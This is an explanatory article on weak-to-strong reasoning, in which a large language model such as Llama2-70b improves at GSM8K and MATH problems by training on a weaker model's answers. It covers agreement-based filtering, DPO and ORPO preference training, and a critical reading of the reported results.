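# Weak-to-Strong Reasoning: Improving a Strong Model's Mathematics with a Weaker Model's Answers

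## Training a strong model on a weaker model's answers

Weak-to-strong reasoning is a method for improving a large language model at mathematics when nobody can supply correct solutions and no better model exists to learn from. The only outside help comes from a smaller model that gets many of the problems wrong. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) developed the method on school and competition mathematics in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*. They released the paper in July 2024, and it appeared that November in the Findings of EMNLP, the companion volume to a large annual conference on language processing. All three belonged to the Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR) in Shanghai, which Pengfei Liu leads at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Yuqing Yang and Yan Ma also list Fudan University, and Ma and Liu list the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

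A language model gains most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting model is good at continuing text but often poor at answering a question directly. Developers improve its answers in two main ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples of the task, which changes the model's weights. Prompting with examples, also known as in-context learning, leaves the weights unchanged. The user places a few solved problems before the new one, and the model continues the pattern. In mathematics, an example normally contains a question, a reasoning chain (the step-by-step written working) and a final answer.

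Either way, the examples have to be solved first. Yang and colleagues classify the usual training methods by whether they need correct answers, a stronger model, or both.

| Way of training | Source of the examples | Correct answers | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic supervised | A large stock of labelled data | Required | Optional |
| Distillation | A stronger model's output | Not required | Required |
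| Self-improvement | The model's own output, checked against accurate feedback | Required | Optional |
| Semi-supervised | A small set of high-quality data | Required | Optional |
| Weak-to-strong | A weaker model's output | Not required | Not required |

Weak-to-strong learning is the only one of the five that uses neither. People would also lack both if they had to train an AI system on work beyond their own competence, and that prospect prompted this line of research.

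### The OpenAI experiment of 2023

Nobody can yet run an experiment in which people supervise a system far more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed a substitute experiment, with a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system. Their design has three steps.

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label a fresh set of examples. Its accuracy is the weak floor.
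2. Fine-tune a large model on those labels, errors included. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from floor to ceiling that the second step covers. Writing $F$ for the weak floor, $C$ for the strong ceiling and $W$ for the accuracy reached in the second step:

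$$\text{PGR} = \frac{W - F}{C - F}$$

A PGR of 0 means the large model ended up no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have if every label had been right. Any PGR above 0 counts as weak-to-strong generalization.

Training rewards the large model for copying the weak labels, so it is not obvious that PGR should ever exceed 0. With unlimited data, a model that fitted the labels faithfully would reproduce every mistake and have a PGR of exactly 0. Burns and colleagues hoped for better because a large pretrained model probably already represents the task well internally, so the weak labels only have to elicit that ability rather than teach anything new. They found some copying and some elicitation. The large models agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which means that they had copied some errors. Yet larger models copied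 fewer errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to fit them.

The models all came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Results depended heavily on the task. On 22 language datasets converted to yes/no questions, PGR exceeded 20% even across very wide gaps between supervisor and student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, where the model had to name the best move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size. On reward modelling, PGR was usually only about 10%. This task involves predicting which of several chatbot replies a person would prefer, and companies use such predictions to train assistants like ChatGPT.

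Burns and colleagues then looked for ways to discourage the copying. The most successful on the language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is a number that measures how far a model's predictions lie from their targets, and training works by shrinking it. In plain fine-tuning the target is the weak model's label. The confidence loss mixes in the strong model's own verdict. For a yes/no question, let $f_w$ be the probability of "yes" according to the weak model and $f$ the probability according to the strong one. Let $\hat{f}_t$ equal 1 if $f$ is above a threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. The new target is

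$$(1-\alpha)\, f_w + \alpha\, \hat{f}_t$$

where $\alpha$ climbs from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training for the largest students, and to 0.5 for the rest. Suppose the weak model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the strong model gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. Plain fine-tuning pulls the strong model down towards 0.3. With $\alpha$ at 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and the strong model keeps its answer.

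With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, estimates that GPT-4 trained this way on a GPT-2-level model's labels typically performs between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The method did not work on the ChatGPT preference data.

The confidence loss also has no natural counterpart for written solutions, because its threshold $t$ is hard to set for them. Burns and colleagues set $t$ so that exactly half the examples in each batch count as "yes", because they had balanced the datasets that way. They say this is practical only when there are few possible labels. In mathematics, the same correct argument can be worded in countless ways, and nobody knows beforehand what share of a batch should end in which answer. Making the strong model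 surer of its preferred wording would do little to determine whether the answer is right. Chess was the only task in the 2023 study where the model had to generate its answer, and that answer was a single move. The team left complicated generative tasks for later work.

They had also tried a simpler method, discarding the labels the weak model was least sure about. This helped when the labels were around 60% accurate on questions where guessing gives 50%, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70 to 80%. Yang and colleagues later discarded data too, using a different test for what to keep.

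### The same experiment with mathematics

Yang and colleagues applied the three-step design to two standard collections of problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first, GSM8K, which contains 8,500 grade-school word problems. In a typical problem, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the task is to find the total. The solution halves 48 to get 24, then adds the two to get 72. Standard solutions take two to eight such calculations. The second collection, MATH (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021), consists of much harder competition problems.

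Yang and colleagues split each dataset's training problems in half. They trained the weak model on the first half with its gold solutions (the correct ones supplied with the dataset), then had it write solutions to the second half. The strong model received the second half's questions and the weak model's attempts at them, but not the gold solutions. For MATH, each half held 6,000 problems, and another 500 were used for testing. The GSM8K training set has only 7,473 problems, so the team added similar material from an earlier GAIR project to bring each half to 7,000, and tested on 1,319 problems.

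Correct answers therefore enter the experiment indirectly, through the weak model, which was trained on several thousand correct solutions to problems of the same kind. Yang and colleagues note that without some such training, the weak model could hardly give useful supervision.

The strong model was Meta's Llama2-70b, and the three weak models were Meta's Llama2-7b, Google's Gemma-2b and Mistral AI's Mistral-7b. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. The team adjusted every weight in the weak models but trained the strong model with LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small add-on to each layer. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones perform better, so the scores below are useful for comparing training methods but don't measure how well AI does mathematics today.

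### Training on everything the weak model wrote

The obvious first attempt is to fine-tune the strong model on all the weak model's solutions, both right and wrong. Yang and colleagues call this full weak fine-tuning and use it as their baseline. The scores are the percentage of test problems for which a model's final answer is correct.

| Dataset | Weak model | Weak floor | Full weak fine-tuning | Strong ceiling | PGR |
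|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama2-7b | 33.81 | 42.38 | 71.95 | 22.47% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2b | 25.17 | 29.04 | 71.95 | 8.27% |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7b | 59.51 | 61.33 | 71.95 | 14.63% |
| MATH | Llama2-7b | 4.40 | 5.80 | 17.80 | 10.45% |
| MATH | Gemma-2b | 11.60 | 10.00 | 17.80 | −25.81% |
| MATH | Mistral-7b | 13.60 | 14.40 | 17.80 | 19.05% |

The last column is the strong model's gain over its supervisor, as a percentage of the gain it would have made by reaching the ceiling. In the first row, the strong model gained 42.38 − 33.81 = 8.57 points, and reaching the ceiling would have meant a gain of 71.95 − 33.81 = 38.14 points. The result is 8.57 / 38.14 = 0.2247, or 22.47%.

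On GSM8K, the strong model always beat its supervisor, but never by much. With Gemma-2b as the supervisor, the strong model had 35 times as many weights but scored less than 4 points higher, and almost 43 points below its own score with gold solutions. That PGR of 8% is about as low as OpenAI's reward-modelling result and well below what Burns and colleagues found on yes/no questions.

On MATH, with Gemma-2b supervising, the strong model scored 10.0%, below its supervisor's 11.6%. Yang and colleagues treat this as evidence that plain fine-tuning, adequate for classification and chess, falls short on difficult reasoning. That may well be right, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. On a test of 500 problems, the gap is eight problems, which is about what chance alone could produce. The PGR of −25.81% looks large mainly because the floor and ceiling are so close together. With Mistral-7b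 supervising, they are only 4.2 points apart, so one more correct answer would move the PGR by almost 5 percentage points. Yang and colleagues found little meaning in how PGR varied between weak models, and they report plain accuracy in their main results. The GSM8K shortfall against the ceiling is better evidence for their conclusion because it is far too large to be noise.

Llama2-70b is better at arithmetic than its zero-shot scores indicate. Yang and colleagues tested it with no additional training and no examples in the prompt. It solved 12.36% of GSM8K problems when asked directly and 18.35% when prompted to think step by step. On MATH, it scored 6.40% and 7.20%. Meta, however, reported a GSM8K score of 56.8% for the same model in *Llama 2* (2023). Yang and colleagues also got 56.48% on GSM8K by placing four of Gemma-2b's solutions in the prompt, with no guarantee that any of them was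 correct. Four unreliable examples cannot have taught the model arithmetic, and the team concludes that it had the skill from pretraining but did not use it when given only the question.

That reading is compelling for GSM8K, although part of the zero-shot deficit may come from the form of the answers, since a model that has only learned to continue text may drift off topic or never state a clear answer. The team did add a second prompt, beginning "The answer is", to extract one. The case is weaker for MATH. Meta measured 13.5% there, and even fine-tuning on gold solutions brought the model only to 17.8%, so it had little hidden skill to elicit.

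With four of Gemma-2b's solutions in its prompt, the strong model scored 56.48%, roughly twice its supervisor's accuracy. Full weak fine-tuning, which used all 7,000 solutions, reduced its accuracy to 29.04%, close to the supervisor's. Yang and colleagues therefore first trained the strong model only on problems where it and the weak model reached the same final answer. They then used the weak model's mistakes as examples of what to avoid.

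## Agreement between two models as a sign of a correct answer

A mathematics problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so an answer that two models both reach is more likely to be right than an answer that only one of them reaches. Yang and colleagues use this agreement in place of gold solutions in Stage I, the first half of their method. They call the test final-answer consistency and apply it in four steps.

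1. The weak model writes a solution to every question in the second half of the training set.
2. The untrained strong model answers the same questions with four of the weak model's solutions, picked at random, in its prompt. This is weak in-context learning.
3. The team compares the two final answers to each question and keeps the question only if they match. Each surviving question then has two solutions, which end in the same answer but can reach it by different working.
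4. The team fine-tunes three copies of the strong model: one on the weak model's surviving solutions, one on the strong model's own, and one on both.

An optional second round repeats the filter. Two copies of the strong model, one trained on the weak model's solutions and the other on the strong model's own, each answer all the questions again, this time with no examples in the prompt. Where their answers match, the team puts their solutions into a new training set and fine-tunes the original strong model on it. They ran two rounds on GSM8K but only one on MATH, because the first round's data were too inaccurate for a second.

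The GSM8K scores after the second round are below. The figure in brackets is pass@10, the percentage of problems for which at least one of ten sampled solutions is right.

| Weak model | Trained on weak solutions | Trained on own solutions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 57.47 (77.26) | 63.76 (81.05) | 62.62 (86.28) |
| Gemma-2b | 45.03 (71.49) | 60.12 (80.14) | 56.03 (85.14) |
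| Mistral-7b | 66.72 (85.67) | 66.64 (84.08) | 68.39 (88.70) |

Yang and colleagues use the copy trained on both as their Stage I model, even though the copy trained on its own solutions was more accurate with two of the three weak models. They chose it for its pass@10, the share of problems solved at least once in ten tries. With Gemma-2b as the supervisor, its pass@10 was 85.14%, against 80.14% for the copy trained on its own solutions. The second stage learns by comparing different attempts at the same problem, so it needs a model whose attempts vary. With Llama2-7b as the supervisor, the copy trained on its own solutions wrote nearly the same solution all ten times on more than 36% of the training questions.

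### How reliable agreement is

Let $p$ be the weak model's accuracy, $q$ the strong model's, and $c$ the chance that two wrong answers happen to coincide. If the two models succeed and fail independently, they are both right with probability $pq$, and they agree on a wrong answer with probability $(1-p)(1-q)c$. The chance that an agreed answer is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{agreement}) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)\,c}$$

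On GSM8K, Gemma-2b is right about 25% of the time and the prompted strong model about 56%. Suppose that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 6% of the time. Out of 1,000 problems, they would both be right on 140 and give the same wrong answer on about 20, so about 88% of the agreed answers would be correct. Now suppose that each model is right only 10% of the time, as on a much harder test. They would both be right on 10 problems and give the same wrong answer on about 49, so only 17% of the agreed answers would be correct. Filtering by agreement therefore works best on problems the models can already often solve.

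Yang and colleagues checked the agreed answers against gold answers they had held back. On GSM8K, the agreed answers were correct 87.97% of the time with Gemma-2b, 89.82% with Llama2-7b and 92.38% with Mistral-7b. The first figure matches the 88% above, but this is weak evidence for the formula because the 6% was a guess. On MATH with Llama2-7b, 46.11% of the agreed answers were correct. That is ten times Llama2-7b's own accuracy on the test problems, but more than half the training examples still ended in a wrong answer.

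With the other two weak models, the filter kept few of the 6,000 MATH questions, only 448 with Gemma-2b and 584 with Mistral-7b. The team added randomly chosen questions on which the models had disagreed, bringing the sets up to 1,000 and 2,000. The reported accuracies, 30 to 32% with Gemma-2b and about 25% with Mistral-7b, come from these mixed sets, so they are little evidence of how well the filter works.

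The published counts allow an estimate of accuracy for the agreed questions alone. Gemma-2b solved 644 of the 6,000 questions, and 304 of its solutions in the diluted set of 1,000 were correct. If the 552 added questions were typical of the disagreements, about 266 of the 448 agreed answers were correct, or 60%. The same calculation gives 63% for Mistral-7b. Adding the questions therefore cut the accuracy of the training data by half or more, yet the results changed little. Before the addition, the models trained on both kinds of solution scored 13.2% with Gemma-2b and 14.2% with Mistral-7b. Afterwards they scored 14.2% and 14.8%, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which weak model. Either way, the scores changed by at most eight test problems.

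These estimates also show that the independence assumption is wrong, but the error favours the method. The strong model agreed with about 41% of Gemma-2b's correct answers. If the two models had succeeded independently, that share would have been close to the strong model's overall accuracy on MATH, which Meta put at 13.5%. Correct answers therefore coincide far more often than $pq$ implies, and the obvious explanation is that both models get the easy problems right.

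Wrong answers can coincide too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on one set and 60% on the other, where random choice would have given 13% and 33%. The more accurate the models were, the more often their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies. A mathematics problem with an open-ended answer allows more distinct wrong answers, so $c$ should be lower there. But if $c$ were 0.42 instead of 0.06, the figure in the GSM8K example would drop from 88% to 50%.

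*LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a more recent test, is reassuring about mathematics. Its panel of four models from different families never agreed unanimously on a wrong answer across 530 mathematics problems. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the panel agreed on a wrong answer six times, and the analysis counts four of these as real shared errors. In one, all four models gave an energy per mole instead of per gram. In another, they set up a counting problem the same way and all reached 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. A filter based on agreement can't catch mistakes like these, because every model makes them for the same reason.

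The two models in Stage I are also less independent of each other than the members of such a panel. The strong model's prompt includes four of the weak model's solutions, and it may copy a recurring error from them. In the second round, both models are copies of Llama2-70b trained on the same questions with the same final answers, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Even so, the second round raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.8 to 3.8 points for the copies trained on a single kind of solution.

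Final-answer consistency does not check the working, and faulty reasoning can still lead to the right answer. Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o check up to 1,000 solutions from each training set for faulty steps. On GSM8K, between 72.5% and 80.1% of solutions had none, which is 12 to 17 percentage points below the accuracy of the final answers. On MATH with Llama2-7b, 32% of the weak model's solutions and 39% of the strong model's had none.

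### What Stage I adds to prompting

To measure the effect of the filter alone, the team compared three training sets for GSM8K: all the solutions from one source, only those that passed the agreement test, and only those with a correct final answer. The last set requires gold answers and shows what a perfect filter would achieve. The gains below are in percentage points over training on all the solutions, after one round.

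| Weak model | Whose solutions | Keeping agreed answers | Keeping correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | Weak model's | +11.30 | +11.83 |
| Llama2-7b | Strong model's own | +2.57 | +5.15 |
| Gemma-2b | Weak model's | +13.87 | +17.36 |
| Gemma-2b | Strong model's own | +0.60 | +5.25 |
| Mistral-7b | Weak model's | +4.63 | +6.22 |
| Mistral-7b | Strong model's own | +3.11 | +4.32 |

Agreement is a good replacement for gold answers when filtering the weak model's solutions, achieving between 74% and 96% of the possible gain. It helps much less when filtering the strong model's own solutions, and hardly at all with Gemma-2b. Fine-tuning on all of the strong model's solutions gave 58.61%, and filtering them by agreement raised that to 59.21%.

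Who wrote the solutions matters more. After the filter, the two training sets contain the same questions and final answers. With Gemma-2b as the supervisor, GPT-4o judged the solutions in the two sets about equally sound (73.1% and 73.8%). Yet the strong model scored 42.91% after training on Gemma-2b's solutions and 59.21% after training on its own. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would have written. With Mistral-7b, a much better supervisor, the difference disappeared.

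The paper's headline result for Stage I, an improvement of 26.99 points with Gemma-2b as the supervisor, is the Stage I model's 56.03% minus the 29.04% from full weak fine-tuning. But prompting alone had already given 56.48%, which is six more of the 1,319 problems than the Stage I model solved. Most of the 26.99 points therefore come from avoiding the damage that full weak fine-tuning does. The copy trained on its own solutions did improve on prompting, by 3.64 points.

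Even that gain depends on which four examples were in the prompt. With a better set, prompting alone reached 64.06%, higher than any of the Stage I copies in the main experiment with Gemma-2b. The team then had the strong model answer the training questions again with the new examples, filtered its solutions by agreement and fine-tuned it on them. It scored 64.75%, a gain of 0.69 points, or about nine problems. Yang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the better examples, saying only that the choice is difficult and outside the scope of the paper. This matters because anyone who picks examples by testing them on problems with known answers is using gold answers.

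Fine-tuning had even less room to help in preliminary tests with Llama3-70b, Meta's next model of that size, because prompting brought out most of the model's ability on both GSM8K and MATH. Fine-tuning made little difference or made results worse, which the team attributes to unstable training.

### Filters that discard the hard problems

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reports large improvements from fine-tuning Llama 3 70B on the same two sets of training questions. Its filter needs only the weak model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model answers each question ten times, and its confidence is the share of its solutions that end in the most common answer. The filter keeps the questions on which confidence reaches a chosen threshold.

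Stricter thresholds gave more accurate training data but easier questions. MATH rates difficulty from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 3.48 to 2.66 as the threshold rose. The share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.79% to 4.31%. At the strictest setting, where all ten answers had to match, the strong model scored 22.6% on MATH, below both the 27.2% it scored after training on everything and the weak model's 23.8%.

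Shi and colleagues therefore added a second stage to bring hard questions back. The newly trained strong model answered each discarded question ten times, and the team added the model's confident answers to the training set. They then trained the original strong model again on the larger set.

| Dataset | Weak floor | Full weak fine-tuning | After the filter | With hard questions restored | Strong ceiling |
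|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.8 | 75.2 | 80.28 | 81.50 | 80.36 |
| MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 33.2 |

The final scores are above the strong ceiling, so fine-tuning can evidently achieve more than it does with gold solutions. But the comparison has two problems. Shi and colleagues do not report how well the untrained strong model does with a few examples in its prompt, and Yang and colleagues found that Llama3-70b needed little more than that. The scores are also the best from eight filter thresholds and 15 or 16 second-stage combinations, all measured on the test problems. The right threshold varies widely, and somebody without gold answers would have no obvious way to choose it. A pair of DeepSeek models, for example, did best on MATH with a threshold of 30%, but at 70% they did slightly worse than when trained on everything.

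Agreement has a mixed record outside mathematics. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) tested a filter that keeps a multiple-choice question when two weak models give the same answer. Compared with an equally large random selection, it helped five of eight strong models by between 0.1 and 2 points. It hurt the other three, which were the largest models in their family, by about a point. The paper's own filter did better. It uses a small network to estimate from the weak model's internal activations whether the answer is right, but training this network requires gold answers to related questions. On chess, this filter also favoured easier puzzles, and the largest student still scored 44.1%, against 39.9% with gold labels, which suggests that an easier training set is not always a handicap, at least when nearly all its labels are correct.

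### Whether a more accurate weak model teaches better

The value of a good filter is clearest when the teacher is very weak. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, fine-tuned strong models on long chains of reasoning written by much smaller models. Their student, with 7 billion weights, started at 60.2% on MATH. A teacher with half a billion weights scored 32.2%. Training on everything this teacher wrote lowered the student's score to 52.0%, but training only on the solutions with correct final answers raised it to 69.2%.

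That filter uses gold answers, as did the teachers' own training, which rewarded them for reaching the right result. The experiment therefore shows how much a reliable filter helps, but not how to get one without an answer key.

Yuan and colleagues also show that accuracy is only part of what makes a teacher useful. A teacher with 1.5 billion weights that had been trained to reason at length raised the same student to 71.2%. A 32-billion-weight teacher without that training raised it to only 67.2%, although this teacher was slightly more accurate on MATH (60.4% against 59.0%). Even when the student was trained only on the small teacher's wrong solutions, it reached 70.2%. It must have learned partly how to lay out a long solution, which it can learn even when the final answer is wrong.

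Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this point for a much simpler kind of student, one that learns by linear methods such as fitting a line to data. A fitted line smooths out errors scattered on either side of it but reproduces any error that tilts all the points the same way. Two equally inaccurate teachers can therefore have very different effects. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data alone cannot generally reveal which teacher is better for a given student. Their experiments are all synthetic and don't establish how often this happens in practice.

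Yang and colleagues found that Stage I models scored higher with more accurate weak models on GSM8K, but about the same on MATH. On GSM8K, the weak models scored 25%, 34% and 60%, and the best Stage I models trained with their answers scored 60.12%, 63.76% and 68.39%, respectively. On MATH, Mistral-7b was three times as accurate as Llama2-7b, but the Stage I models trained with their answers scored within a point of each other.

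## Learning from the weak model's mistakes

Stage I leaves out the questions on which the two models disagree. Stage II goes back to the full set and uses the weak model's solutions as examples to follow or to avoid. Yang and colleagues have no gold answers for sorting the solutions, so they sort them by a vote among the Stage I model's own answers.

1. The Stage I model writes ten solutions to each question. The team samples them at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that lets the solutions vary.
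2. The team counts the final answers. The share of the most frequent one is the model's confidence.
3. If the confidence is below 0.6, the team drops the question. Otherwise it treats the most frequent answer as correct.
4. If the weak model gave a different answer, its solution becomes the rejected response, and a random solution from the majority becomes the chosen one. If the weak model gave the same answer, its solution becomes the chosen response, and a random solution from the minority becomes the rejected one.
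5. The team trains the Stage I model on these pairs with preference optimization, which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The result is the Stage II model.

In one GSM8K problem, John has five more roommates than twice as many as Bob, who has 10. The weak model left out the doubling, added 10 and 5, and answered 15. The Stage I model reached 25, by arithmetic in one sample (2 × 10 + 5) and by algebra in another. If eight of its ten samples ended in 25, the confidence in that answer would be 0.8. One of those eight would become the chosen response, and the weak model's solution would become the rejected one.

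If all ten samples end in the weak model's answer, there is no minority solution to reject, and neither the paper nor the instructions Yang and colleagues published with their code describe what happens then. This must be common on easy questions, because a model that gives the same answer 95% of the time will give it ten times in a row about 60% of the time. Skipping these questions would lose little, since the strong model can already solve most of them, but it would raise the share of training pairs that come from questions the weak model got wrong.

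Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran into a similar problem in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, a related method that uses a model's own votes to choose both solutions in every pair. To find solutions to reject, they drew eight more samples at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unusual answers more likely.

They also measured how the confidence threshold affects training. Their model, Llama 3 8B, scored 14.46% on MATH before training. With a threshold of 10%, they had 6,700 pairs, and the chosen solutions were correct 18 percentage points more often than the rejected ones. At 50% they had 1,800 pairs and a difference of 57 points, and at 70% they had about 700 pairs and a difference of 68 points. The trained model did best at 50%, scoring 17.36%. At 70% it scored only 14.76%, probably because too few pairs were left. The threshold of 0.6 that Yang and colleagues chose is therefore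 plausible, but they do not report how often it labelled the right answer as correct. This omission matters most on MATH, where the Stage I model solves only about one test problem in seven.

### Two ways of training on pairs

Yang's team tried two forms of preference optimization. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. For a question $x$ with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

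$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes $y$ in reply to $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the Stage I model, where this training starts. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model has to move from the frozen copy before the loss levels off.

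At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, or about 0.69. The loss depends only on the relative change in the two responses' probabilities, and it falls as the chosen response gains on the rejected one. If training makes the chosen response 150 times less likely and the rejected one 3 million times less likely, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.3, although the model is now much less likely to write the solution it was supposed to learn.

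Jiwoo Hong, Noah Lee and James Thorne introduced odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) in 2024. It needs no frozen copy. Let $|y|$ be the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response, and let $p(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$ be the model's average probability per token. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y^+) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p(y^+)}{1-p(y^+)} - \log \frac{p(y^-)}{1-p(y^-)}\right)$$

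The term weighted by $\lambda$ compares the odds of the two responses and serves much the same purpose as DPO. The term before it is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. It rises whenever that response becomes less likely, so the model can't keep lowering its total loss by making both responses improbable.

### Results on GSM8K and MATH

| Dataset | Weak model | Stage I model | After DPO | After ORPO | Strong ceiling |
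|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama2-7b | 62.62 | 66.19 | 68.16 | 71.95 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2b | 56.03 | 64.52 | 63.91 | 71.95 |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7b | 68.39 | 70.96 | 72.18 | 71.95 |
| MATH | Llama2-7b | 14.00 | 12.00 | 15.00 | 17.80 |
| MATH | Gemma-2b | 14.20 | 11.60 | 16.00 | 17.80 |
| MATH | Mistral-7b | 14.80 | 13.40 | 17.00 | 17.80 |

On GSM8K, both methods helped with every weak model. The better of the two added 50 to 112 correct answers out of 1,319, a gain unlikely to be due to chance. The paper gives no PGR for Stage II, but its floors and ceilings imply about 90% with Llama2-7b, 84% with Gemma-2b and 102% with Mistral-7b. The 102% reflects a lead of three problems over the ceiling, which is effectively a tie.

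Stage II does not always start from the most accurate Stage I copy, so some of the improvement only makes up for a weaker starting point. Measured against the best copy in each case, the gains are 4.4 points with Llama2-7b, 4.4 with Gemma-2b and 3.8 with Mistral-7b. The final 64.52% with Gemma-2b is only six problems better than prompting alone with the better set of four examples.

The gains on MATH are much less certain. ORPO added 5, 9 and 11 correct answers out of 500. A score near 15% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.6 points, or eight problems, which is roughly how much it would vary between random sets of problems. Comparing two models on the same 500 problems calls for a paired test instead, which considers only the problems that one model solved and the other did not.

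If the Stage II model's gain of 11 with Mistral-7b came from solving 11 new problems and losing none, chance would produce such a lopsided result about once in a thousand tries. If it came from solving 41 and losing 30, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in five. The paper reports only totals, which fit either case. Yang and colleagues have released trained weights, so another team could run the test.

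DPO lowered the score by 7 to 13 problems, which is just as uncertain for any single weak model. The difference between the methods is more convincing, with ORPO beating DPO by 15, 22 and 18 problems. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes DPO's drop in performance on MATH to the lack of a term like the one ORPO adds. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because DPO worked well on GSM8K and beat ORPO there with Gemma-2b. The missing term may matter more on MATH because the labels are noisier.

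ORPO also had an advantage in tuning. The team tried three values of $\lambda$ for ORPO but reports no similar search for DPO. The paper describes no validation set separate from the test problems. A cleaner comparison would have added the fine-tuning term to DPO and trained on the same pairs.

### Hard problems and the strong ceiling

Yang and colleagues say that the ORPO-trained model surpasses the strong ceiling on MATH problems of levels 4 and 5, the hardest two, and take this as evidence that learning from incorrect solutions works. The test includes 128 problems at level 4 and 134 at level 5. The paper charts accuracy by level without giving the numbers, so the size of the lead is hard to judge. At an accuracy of 10%, the standard error on 134 problems would be 2.6 points, or three to four problems.

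The ORPO-trained models solved 75, 80 and 85 of the 500 problems, while the model trained on gold solutions solved 89. Any lead the ORPO-trained models have on the hard problems is therefore smaller than their deficit on the easier ones. Even so, the strong model outperformed its supervisor most visibly on the easiest problems. Llama2-7b solved 3 of the 43 level 1 problems, and the strong model it supervised solved more than 30% of them.

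The strong ceiling is also not a true upper limit, because the model that set it had no preference training. Gold answers can supply preference pairs too, and a model trained on those pairs would be a fairer comparison for Stage II.

### What the weak model contributes

The weak model's solutions improved Stage II training on GSM8K, even though the Stage I model's votes decide every label. Yang and colleagues tested this with the Stage I model that Llama2-7b had supervised. They built pairs entirely from the strong model's samples, with a majority solution as the chosen response and a minority solution as the rejected one. After DPO on these pairs, the model scored 62.40%, solving three fewer problems than before the training. After DPO on pairs that included Llama2-7b's solutions, it scored 66.19%, solving 50 more problems than with pairs from the strong model alone.

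The paper's explanation is that self-generated pairs only rank frequent answers above rare ones, and the model already produces the frequent ones more often. The weak model's errors add something that the strong model's samples lack. This result is the paper's best evidence that the weak model contributes to Stage II, though it comes from one dataset, one weak model and one training method.

The two sets of pairs also cover different questions. A question on which all ten samples agree can't produce a self-generated pair, but it can produce a pair with the weak model's solution if the weak model got it wrong. Including the weak model's solutions therefore adds questions on which the majority answer is especially likely to be right.

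Stage II may also help by undoing some of the Stage I model's imitation of the weak model's style. The Stage I model learned partly from the weak model's solutions, which were usually worse training material than the strong model's own, and Stage II rejects most of these solutions when the supervisor is poor. This would fit the GSM8K results, where the gain was largest with Gemma-2b, the least accurate supervisor, and smallest with Mistral-7b, the most accurate. An experiment that rejected all the weak model's solutions, including the correct ones, would help to separate the two explanations.

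Prasad and colleagues got good results without a weak model. They sampled eight solutions per question from Llama 3 8B, then trained it to favour its most frequent answer over its least frequent one. They repeated the process with the improved model, adding new problems that a language model had written. The scores below are for a single answer per problem, after two rounds of training.

| Training | Gold answers in training | GSM8K | MATH |
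|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 41.17 | 14.46 |
| Fine-tuning on majority solutions | No | 56.71 | 16.96 |
| Preference training on the model's own votes | No | 63.91 | 19.72 |
| Preference training on gold answers | Yes | 64.29 | 20.32 |

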